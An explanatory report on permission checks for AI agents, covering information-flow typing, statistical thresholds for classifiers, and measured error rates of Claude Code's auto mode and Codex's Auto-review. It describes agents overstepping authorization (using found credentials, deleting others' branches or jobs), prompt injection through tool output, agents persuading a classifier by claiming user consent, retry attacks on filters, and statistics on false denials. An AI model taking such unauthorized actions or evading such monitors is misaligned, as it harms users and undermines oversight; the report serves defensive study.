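Cedar evaluates each request separately. Suppose the assistant reads the salary sheet, copies some figures into the body of an email and attaches the press release. The attachment is public, so a rule about attachments allows the email. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about sequences of actions, such as one that stops an agent from contacting outsiders after it has accessed confidential data. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that Dogwood keeps Cedar's default deny. The rule about contacting outsiders would stop the email, but it would also stop the assistant from sending the press release alone, because it depends on what the assistant has read, not on what the email contains.

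Information-flow types are more precise. A type is a description that a programming language attaches to a piece of data, such as "number" or "text". An information-flow type also records how confidential the data is, and a checker follows these labels through the program before it runs. The assistant's script might look like this:

```
release  = read("press-release")      // public
salaries = read("salary-sheet")       // confidential
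note     = release + total(salaries)  // confidential

send(customer, release)               // accepted
send(customer, note)                  // rejected

if total(salaries) > 1000000:
    send(customer, "yes")             // rejected
```

The note combines public and confidential data, so it gets the stricter label. The last line is less obvious, because the word "yes" isn't confidential. But the customer learns something about the salaries from whether the message arrives. The checker therefore also keeps track of the data that determined whether a line runs. If d is the label of the data, c the label of the condition and r the most confidential level that the recipient may see, the script may send the data only if

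max(d, c) ≤ r,

where public ranks below confidential. For the customer, r is public. In the last line d is public but c is confidential, so the checker rejects it.

A script that passes has a property called noninterference, meaning that changing the confidential inputs can't change what the customer receives. Basic versions of the guarantee don't cover indirect clues, such as how long the script takes or whether it finishes. Because no method can recognise every script with this property, the checker must refuse some harmless ones. For example, it would reject a script that sends the customer `total(salaries) - total(salaries)`, although the result is always zero.

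The check doesn't depend on who wrote the script, so it suits code written by an AI agent, which can revise a rejected script and try again. The trusted base includes the checker and the declared labels of every function that brings data in or sends it out. If the script can reach an unlabeled network library, it can send data out without the checker detecting it.

Useful scripts sometimes need to release a result that depends on confidential data, such as the company's total wage bill for its published accounts. Languages with information-flow types usually provide an explicit operation for lowering a label. A verifier must approve this, as with any lowered label, or the assistant could release anything.

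Some labels aren't available before a script runs. A script may open whichever file a user names, so the checker can't identify the file in advance. It can treat the contents as confidential or require the script to test the file's label before sending anything. Either way, the result depends on the label in the document store.

### When the labels or the policy are wrong

If the nightly classifier wrongly labels the draft price list "public", all of these checks will pass and the assistant will send it. The validator will find a label of the right type. The solver will prove, correctly, that the assistant can send only documents labelled "public", and the type checker will track that label through every line of the script.

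Whether a policy can safely rely on an attribute depends partly on where the attribute comes from. In AWS's example of a bulk discount, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The policy can still safely test the quantity if the tool then orders exactly that amount. A label marking a document as public is different, because sending the document doesn't make the label true. If the model supplied the label, anyone who could mislead the model could get private documents out. The checkpoint must therefore read the label from the document store.

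The stated policy can also be wrong. Cedar's documentation says users are responsible for writing rules that match their intentions, and the solver can check only the properties that someone specifies. If the company forgets to write a rule about embargoes, the solver can prove that the assistant follows the policy even when the assistant sends Thursday's press release on Tuesday.

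## Error costs, thresholds and statistical bounds

For some requests, such as sending a new brochure or a reply to a customer's question, the company may have no sound verifier, only the classifier's score. It can refuse all such requests, or choose a threshold and accept some false permissions. It can choose the threshold by weighing the cost of each kind of error, or by capping the rate of false permissions and then refusing as few good requests as possible.

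### Weighing the costs

Let p be the probability that a request is legitimate, C_perm the cost of a false permission and C_deny the cost of a false denial. Allowing the request costs (1 − p) × C_perm on average, and refusing it costs p × C_deny. Allowing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_perm < p × C_deny,

which rearranges to

p > C_perm / (C_perm + C_deny).

If a false permission costs 1,000 and a false denial costs 1, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Applied to the five documents scored earlier, the formula gives these results:

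| C_perm : C_deny | Threshold | Documents the assistant may send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | press release, manual, draft price list, slides |
| 10 : 1 | 0.909 | press release, manual |
| 30 : 1 | 0.968 | press release |
| 1,000 : 1 | 0.999 | none |

In the last row, the system refuses to send even the press release outside the company. Its score of 0.98 leaves a 2% chance of losing 1,000, so sending it would lose 20 on average, while refusing would lose about 1.

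The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 99.9% of the documents scoring 0.999 are public. If only 99% are, sending one costs 10 on average, about ten times as much as refusing it. A small test would often miss the difference, because a sample of 100 such documents has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no confidential ones. Some language models don't supply suitable probabilities. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, note that Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models has no option to return the probabilities behind an answer, and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

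The costs are also hard to quantify. *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty* (Molloy, Dickens et al., 2011) defines the cost of a false denial as the lost benefit of the access plus any further damage, such as a breached service agreement. A credit-card company can express both in money. But when a soldier asks for secret documents, refusing may endanger the mission and granting may expose informants, and these harms have no common unit. The paper suggests estimating a range of conversion rates and using a pessimistic one for losses. The choice matters because raising C_perm from 100 to 1,000 moves the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999, which cuts the tolerated chance of error by a factor of ten.

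### Asking instead of deciding

The system can also abstain, which means passing the decision to someone else. Suppose that asking costs c and that the answer is always right. Asking is cheaper than allowing when c is below (1 − p) × C_perm, and cheaper than refusing when c is below p × C_deny. If c is small enough to leave a middle band, the cheapest policy is to:

- allow the request if p is at least 1 − c/C_perm;
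- refuse it if p is at most c/C_deny;
- ask in all other cases.

Statisticians call this kind of rule Chow's rule. The State Department's two thresholds for cables follow the same pattern. If a wrong approval costs 1,000, a wrong refusal costs 1 and asking a person costs 0.1, the system allows requests that score 0.9999 or higher and refuses those that score 0.1 or lower. It refuses to send the salary sheet, which scores 0.08, and asks a person to decide on the other four documents.

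The result changes if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad requests and never refuses a good one. Each bad request sent for review then adds an average loss of 10, so refusing outright gives a lower expected loss for any request below about 0.92. Of the five documents, only the press release is still worth reviewing.

Molloy and colleagues tested a version of Chow's rule for networks where contacting the central server, which holds the full policy, is slow, expensive or sometimes impossible. Each local checkpoint had classifiers trained on the server's past answers. It decided for itself only when the expected benefit justified the risk, and otherwise asked the server.

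They also accounted for the uncertainty of a short track record. When calculating possible damage, they replaced p, the estimated probability that the classifier is right, with a pessimistic value, such as the average over the worst 5% of the values that the record makes plausible. A classifier that has been right eight times out of eight might have an ordinary estimate of 0.90 and a pessimistic one of about 0.65. After 98 right answers out of 98, the estimates would be 0.99 and about 0.96.

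The policy came from a large corporation and covered 852 users and 881 permissions. In simulations of up to 100,000 requests, the method cut queries to the server by as much as 75%, and its net benefit was at least as high as when always querying the server or storing past answers. When the researchers acted on every classifier answer, however uncertain, a small number of errors caused heavy losses.

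These results assume fairly mild penalties. In the scenario labelled "military", the penalty for a false permission was only four times that for a query, so the basic rule would allow any request with at least a 75% chance of being legitimate. The researchers also simulated the requests and assumed that the central server never made mistakes.

### Capping the rate of false permissions

A company that can't put a price on a leak may still be able to set a limit, such as releasing at most 1% of the confidential documents that the assistant tries to send. Neyman–Pearson classification caps the false-permission rate at a chosen level α and minimises the false-denial rate within that cap. The score only has to rank requests well and need not be a calibrated probability. A poor ranking leads to more false denials but doesn't break the cap.

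An ordinary classifier minimises the total number of errors, which favours the more common class. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two overlapping groups, one twice as large as the other. If the smaller group represents bad requests and the larger one good requests, minimising total errors allows 25.7% of the bad requests. Capping that rate at 5% raises the false-denial rate from about 9% to about 36%.

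If the threshold is lowered until 5% of the bad requests in a test set get through, it has about an even chance of breaking a 5% cap, because a test set is about as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate below 5%.

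Their own rule leaves a margin. The company first chooses δ, the chance it will accept of ending up with a threshold that breaks the cap, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside n bad requests that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest: t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₙ.
3. For each position k, calculate v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from j = k to j = n. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
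4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and allow only requests that score above tₖ.

The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of all bad requests would exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the cap only if it is lower than the ideal one, which requires at least k of the n examples to score below the ideal threshold. Each example does so with probability 1 − α, so v(k) is the probability that at least k of them do.

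The rule works with any classifier that produces a score, and researchers still use it. For example, *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data arranged in multidimensional arrays.

### How many bad examples a cap requires

The strictest threshold the rule can choose is the highest score among the bad examples. Its chance of breaking the cap is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the rule needs

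n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum numbers are:

| Cap on the false-permission rate | Bad examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Making the cap ten times stricter takes about ten times as many examples, and no finite number can establish a rate of zero. The largest sample, 29,956, is more than three times the number of confidential documents the company owns. Bad requests are also rare. If they make up 2% of all requests, as in the worked example, people would have to review about 15,000 requests to find 299 bad ones, and about 1.5 million to find 29,956.

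With exactly 299 examples, the threshold must be at least as high as every bad example's score. One confidential document that looks very much like a brochure could therefore push the threshold high enough to block most of the real brochures. With 473 examples, one bad example is allowed to score above the threshold, and with 1,000, four are.

Tong and colleagues faced the same shortage in data used to forecast state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. Their method uses half of those 60 to train the classifier, leaving 30 to set the threshold. That is too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. For users who could tolerate up to 40% false alarms, they suggested capping the miss rate at 20%.

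The same arithmetic applies to published error rates. Park and colleagues' PolicyGuard wrongly allowed 13 of 368 sensitive messages, or 3.5%. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with such a test, and here it is about 5.6% at 95% confidence. Even that figure covers only further messages like the synthetic ones in the test. (Some of the evidence on the deployed classifier in the next section comes from a small test set too.)

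People also mislabel examples. If some examples labelled bad are really good, their high scores push the threshold up and cause false denials. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for mislabelled examples by choosing a lower threshold, although its guarantee is exact only as the samples grow large. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if reviewers miss the most deceptive confidential documents, those documents never enter the test set and the threshold comes out too low.

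### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, needs fewer examples because it makes a weaker promise. For permission decisions, it uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is again the number of held-out bad requests and m is the number that score above the threshold. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next bad request as if the system will wrongly allow it. If that request comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all n + 1, and its chance of getting through is at most α.

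For a 1% cap, this takes only 99 bad examples instead of 299, but the guarantee is an average over all the test sets the company might have collected. With 99 examples and the threshold at the highest bad score, there is a 37% chance that the true false-permission rate is above 1%. Lower rates from other possible test sets would bring the average down to 1%, but the company has only one test set.

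| Held-out bad examples | May exceed the threshold: Neyman–Pearson, 95% confidence | May exceed the threshold: conformal risk control, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | no threshold qualifies | 0 |
| 299 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 |

A bound that holds on average may be good enough for a vendor that sets thresholds separately for hundreds of customers, but a single company that wants to know about its own threshold needs one that holds with 95% confidence.

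Conformal risk control also assumes that raising the threshold never adds a false permission. This is true of a threshold on a single score, but the equivalent assumption can fail for other settings, such as the wording of a classifier's instructions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

### Share of what?

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or typed entry before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a threshold, a second model recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user.

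Their formula limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including harmless ones. This is much weaker than a cap on the share of bad requests that get through. In the company's worked example, 2% of requests are bad, so a system could meet a 5% limit of this kind by allowing everything. At a 1% setting, if the system stops half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those carried out can be harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe this setting as ensuring that at most 1% are.

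On its developers' own test of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks, the system carried out harmful actions at a rate of 2.2% and intervened needlessly at a rate of 9.8%. The rate of needless intervention was 19.2% on the harmful tasks and 0.4% on the harmless ones. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another team, the system flagged 76% of the unsafe cases but also 54% of the safe ones.

### Averages that hide a rare group

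Even a cap on the right rate can allow a much higher rate within one group of requests. Suppose payroll files make up 2% of the company's confidential documents. If the assistant tries to send each confidential document once, a 1% cap over all of them still permits the release of half the payroll files, as long as no other confidential documents get out. In general, if a group makes up a share q of the total, an overall cap of α guarantees only that the rate within the group is at most α/q.

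*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in the actions of AI agents. When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body but should never determine the recipient. Fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or a bank account, made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of destination fields.

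Each type of field had its own threshold and limit, which required enough examples of each type. Destinations had between 145 and 531 examples per model, enough for a 1% limit on average. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, so they had to be pooled with other high-risk fields, and the guarantee applies to the pool rather than to credentials alone. Even all the credential examples together, about 91, would support a 95%-confidence limit of only about 3%.

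A company that wants 95% confidence in the limits for several groups at once needs more examples. It can split the 5% chance of failure among the groups, so that each of five groups gets a 1% chance. Establishing a 1% cap on the error rate then takes 459 bad examples per group, or 2,295 in all.

Rahman and colleagues tested their method by replaying recorded runs of agents built on six language models. No attack succeeded, but the method wrongly blocked or changed 30.6% of the harmless fields. When the method rejected every flagged action, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Restoring a flagged field to a trusted value, where one existed, raised the completion rate from 9.9% to 25.2%.

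A separate limit for payroll files is still an average over payroll files. It gives no assurance about one unusual spreadsheet.

### Classifiers that only answer yes or no

Many safety filters built on language models return "block" or "allow" without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The company can change the filter's written instructions instead, but the different versions have no natural order from lax to strict. The Learn-then-Test method handles this case by testing each version separately. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that the method's guarantee does not require the risk to rise or fall consistently from one setting to the next.

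Testing many versions of the instructions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The usual correction divides δ by the number of versions. Certifying a 1% cap takes 299 bad examples for a single version, but at least 597 when choosing among 20.

Jawad and colleagues used this approach on filters that detect malicious instructions, with caps of 10%, 20% and 30% at 90% confidence. When they wrote 20 versions in advance and then tested them, they could not certify any version in 4 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and cap. A second method, which used the test results to guide the writing of new versions, found a certifiable one in all 12. Repeatedly consulting one test set would normally invalidate the result, so this method limits the information revealed by each check.

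Every certified filter kept false permissions within its cap on fresh test data. At the 10% cap, the strictest used, the second method's filters wrongly blocked between 6% and 42% of harmless inputs, depending on the model and dataset. That cap still allows ten times as many false permissions as the 1% cap the company wanted.

### When future requests differ from the test set

All of these bounds assume that future bad requests come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and that the held-out examples are independent of each other. If the company's 299 examples are successive drafts of one price list, they provide little more evidence than a single document. Rahman and colleagues warn that counting several fields from the same agent run as separate examples can overstate the sample size in this way.

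A change in the workload weakens the bound. Suppose the company's threshold has a true false-permission rate of 1%, and the company then acquires a firm whose confidential files the classifier always mistakes for public ones. If these files make up 5% of the bad requests, the overall rate rises to almost 6%. Rahman and colleagues give a general limit for a fixed threshold. The new rate is at most the old rate plus the total variation distance, which the company rarely knows. This distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the old and new mixes of requests differ.

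A change is easier to correct for when only the mix of documents shifts. If the assistant handles more legal documents than before, the company can give legal documents more weight in the test set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works when the weights are known. Reweighting can't help with a kind of document that the test set doesn't contain.

An attacker can search for those cases. One of Rahman and colleagues' tests removed the attacker's exact wording, which the detector had mostly relied on. A threshold set before the change then allowed violations in 4.8% of destination fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Setting new thresholds on examples of the new attack reduced the average to 0.04%, but with the weakest detector, the system then blocked or changed 84% of the harmless fields. The company also can't collect such examples until somebody notices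 the attack.

### Repeated attempts

A cap on the rate does not limit the number of false permissions. If each bad request has an independent chance r of getting through, the chance that at least one of N gets through is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

If the classifier wrongly permits 5% of bad requests, the probability of at least one false permission reaches 64% after 20 attempts, as in the earlier example of a fallible verifier. At 1%, it takes 69 attempts to pass 50%. Even without an attacker, the company's 200 bad requests would have an 87% chance of producing at least one false permission if the classifier met a 1% cap exactly.

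To have a 95% chance of permitting none of 1,000 bad requests, the company would need a false-permission rate of about 0.005%. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier achieves this rate would require testing it on more than 58,000 bad requests.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent. Resending the same file to a classifier that always gives the same answer gives an attacker no new chance of success, and sending a slightly altered version gives less than an independent attempt would. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker try many variants of each malicious input. A filter tuned without a cap missed 37% of attacks on the ordinary test, and after 40 tries per attack it let through at least one variant of 80% of them. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been close to 100%. One of their certified filters, with a cap of 10%, stayed at or below 7% after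 100 tries, but its certificate covers only single attempts. A company can slow such a search by limiting retries after a refusal.

The ceiling still matters when the company relies on a threshold. If the classifier's false-permission rate is exactly 1%, both inside and outside the ceiling, the company can expect 2 false permissions from its 200 bad requests under design A and 0.2 under design B. Those figures hold only while requests resemble the test set. If requests stop resembling it, the ceiling still excludes 180 of the 200, but only the threshold protects the company from the 20 inside it.

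## Evidence from a deployed permission classifier

Companies rarely publish how often their permission classifiers are wrong. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented exception. It began as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of the classifier, and outside researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases.

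### The order of decision

Auto mode takes each action through a fixed sequence:

1. Any fixed rule that denies the action, or that requires a prompt, applies first. Users and their employers write these rules.
2. The fixed allowlist of harmless tools comes next, along with the user's own narrow allow rules, such as one for running tests. Auto mode drops rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because commands that matched them would never reach the classifier.
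3. File edits inside the project pass without a check. Anthropic reasons that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier, and that people can review these edits through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including edits outside the project.

Steps 2 to 4 make up design C, in which either the fixed rules or the classifier may approve an action. Only the deny rules in step 1 limit what can be approved, and any action they don't mention can still pass. Some companies tighten this limit. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. Gusto, a software company, sends its agents' traffic with external tools through a proxy that restricts their permissions before auto mode decides anything.

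The classifier in step 4 has two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a one-word answer. If it approves the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, using step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies the action when the classifier returns no usable verdict, so this part of the system fails closed.

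### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the output of tools, since a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. (A separate filter scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious content.)

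Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the explanations and tool output made it worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When it saw only the tool calls, it wrongly allowed the fewest actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback of this design is missing context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it invented. A similar classifier in front of the company's email assistant would receive a salesperson's request and the command to send a file, but not the text of the file.

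Anthropic has since restored some of the context. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is now given whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code to it. Before the agent runs a command that could discard changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history, the classifier is also given information about which changes those are.

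### Hard denies

The classifier uses more than twenty default block rules, written in ordinary language, that cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization, weakening security and skipping a review. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. But authorization seems to matter only when an action matches a block rule, so the rules work much like a denylist that a model interprets.

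In the current version, Anthropic divides the block rules into two kinds. A listed exception or an explicit request from the user can override a "soft deny" but not a "hard deny". "Force-push this branch", which overwrites a branch's shared history, counts as an explicit request, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The built-in hard deny covers sending data or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

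A hard deny stops the classifier from permitting an action because it mistook something the user said for consent. But a hard deny is still a sentence that a language model has to apply, so it offers no protection if the classifier fails to recognise an upload as a leak. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs organizations to the fixed deny rules in step 1, which the classifier can't override. An organization's soft denies are weaker than its hard denies because an individual developer can add exceptions to them.

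### Error rates at each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | False permissions | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False permissions | 1.8% | 5.7% |

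In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a credential it found. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 30.3% for the true rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% would take at least 59 examples with no misses, more than the 52 tested. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. If the 17% is also an average, the interval is only approximate.

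The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so it can only uphold a denial or turn it into a permission. Let F₁ be the set of actions that the first stage flags and F₂ the set that the second stage would flag. The classifier denies only the actions in F₁ ∩ F₂ and allows any action that either stage approves. The two stages therefore combine as in design C. On any data, adding the second stage can't reduce false permissions or increase false denials.

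The first stage stopped 982 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, and the second stage then released 39 of those 982. Assuming nearly all of the real calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them, and the second stage released about 810 of those.

A default-deny design would instead run the second stage on the calls that the first stage approved, and the second stage could only add denials. That would reduce false permissions, but the false-denial rate could not fall below 8.5%. The slow reasoning stage would also have to run on more than 90% of calls instead of fewer than 10%.

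### Why Anthropic accepted more false permissions

The value of the exchange depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one in every 1,000 actions reaching the classifier is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false denials and adds about 10 false permissions per 100,000 actions. This reduces total harm if a false permission is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false denial. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold drops to about 77 times. Anthropic doesn't give the real share. Deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 780 needless denials.

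Anthropic justifies the choice by arguing that it built auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, and that a system that stops most dangerous actions is a large improvement for them. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises against replacing careful review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

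A false denial usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. But after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 235 classified actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore makes long unattended sessions practical.

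The same limit restricts an agent that keeps trying something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The true figure could be well below that because the attempts are related.

Anthropic also examined the misses. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without giving it permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

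A count of denials can't show whether the classifier is blocking the right actions. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False denials alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false denial.

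### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but often an unclear scope. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each simulated environment contained both items the user was entitled to change and similar ones that belonged to somebody else or had to stay. A fixed policy determined which items each request covered, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner.

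The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed (false permissions) | Authorized actions denied (false denials) |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

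The last row follows from the design, because these edits never reach the classifier. Anthropic argues that people can review the edits later, which works for source code but less well for project files that control live jobs or stored data, as some did in this test.

The 81.0% that Ji and colleagues report is far above Anthropic's 17%, and chance doesn't explain the difference. Their 95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%, doesn't overlap the interval for the 17%. But the two tests measured different things. Anthropic collected mistakes that arose in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Unlike Anthropic's figure, the 81.0% also includes edits that the classifier never saw. The stress test counted any action outside the fixed policy as bad, even a minor one, while Anthropic relied on employees' objections and later flags. Even the 70.3% for actions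 the classifier evaluated is therefore not a second estimate of the rate in normal use.

The stress test is better evidence about the classifier's difficulty in telling which items belong to the user. The request and the command don't always show this, and the classifier isn't given the tool output that might, so it often has to guess. In this test, it made both kinds of error at high rates. Auto mode was stricter when the task involved production systems or other high-impact targets. False permissions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false denials rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

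Ji and colleagues also ran the agent with permission checks turned off. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% under auto mode, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. With one run per task, this difference could be due to chance.

A language model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the policy. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed judgements would change the false-permission rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results describe the classifier as of April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since.

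### Later tests

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The false-permission rate over both groups fell from 12% to 7%, as Anthropic reported in August 2026. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked from. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, where agents rarely do anything so malicious. (In a separate study of human reviewers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers.)

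Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which an attacker uses hostile text to try to take over an agent. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks off, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop.

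In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. Of 682 programming tasks with a built-in danger, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without an approval step in a simpler setup. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

In a second set of 102 tasks, an innocent-looking command would run harmful code. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without approval. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of those. These figures don't measure the classifier that Anthropic deploys, because a different model made the decisions. But any model given only the request and the command would have no basis for telling the harmful version from the harmless one.

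### Flagged production sessions

Tests with artificial tasks can't measure how much harm occurs in real work, so Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 or above on a ten-point scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

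Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at this level that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic examined.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, which weakens the comparison. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions and 63 serious incidents each. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the incidents, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the monitoring tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had blocked something. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so it is unclear whether flagging exaggerates or understates the difference between the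 modes, or by how much.

People also chose which mode to use. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call himself, as Anthropic recommends. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. Session length may bias the comparison the other way, against auto mode, because auto mode makes long sessions easier and longer sessions have more opportunities for something to go wrong.

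The figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they don't show how much it prevents. A stronger study would assign the mode at random and count incidents across all sessions.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, combines a classifier with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It must ask permission to do anything beyond this. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent answers these requests instead of the user.

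*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand, which implies a false-denial rate of 0.9% if the staff were always right. Its false-permission rate was 9.7% on synthetic overeager actions. The rate was 0.7% on three kinds of attack using hostile text, but rose to 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional false permissions were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's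 decision. These rates can't be used to judge whether Codex is safer than Claude Code, because each company wrote its own test.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This may help it identify what a command will affect, but it also exposes it to the agent's arguments and to hostile text. Anthropic removed the agent's messages and tool outputs from its classifier's input to avoid that exposure.

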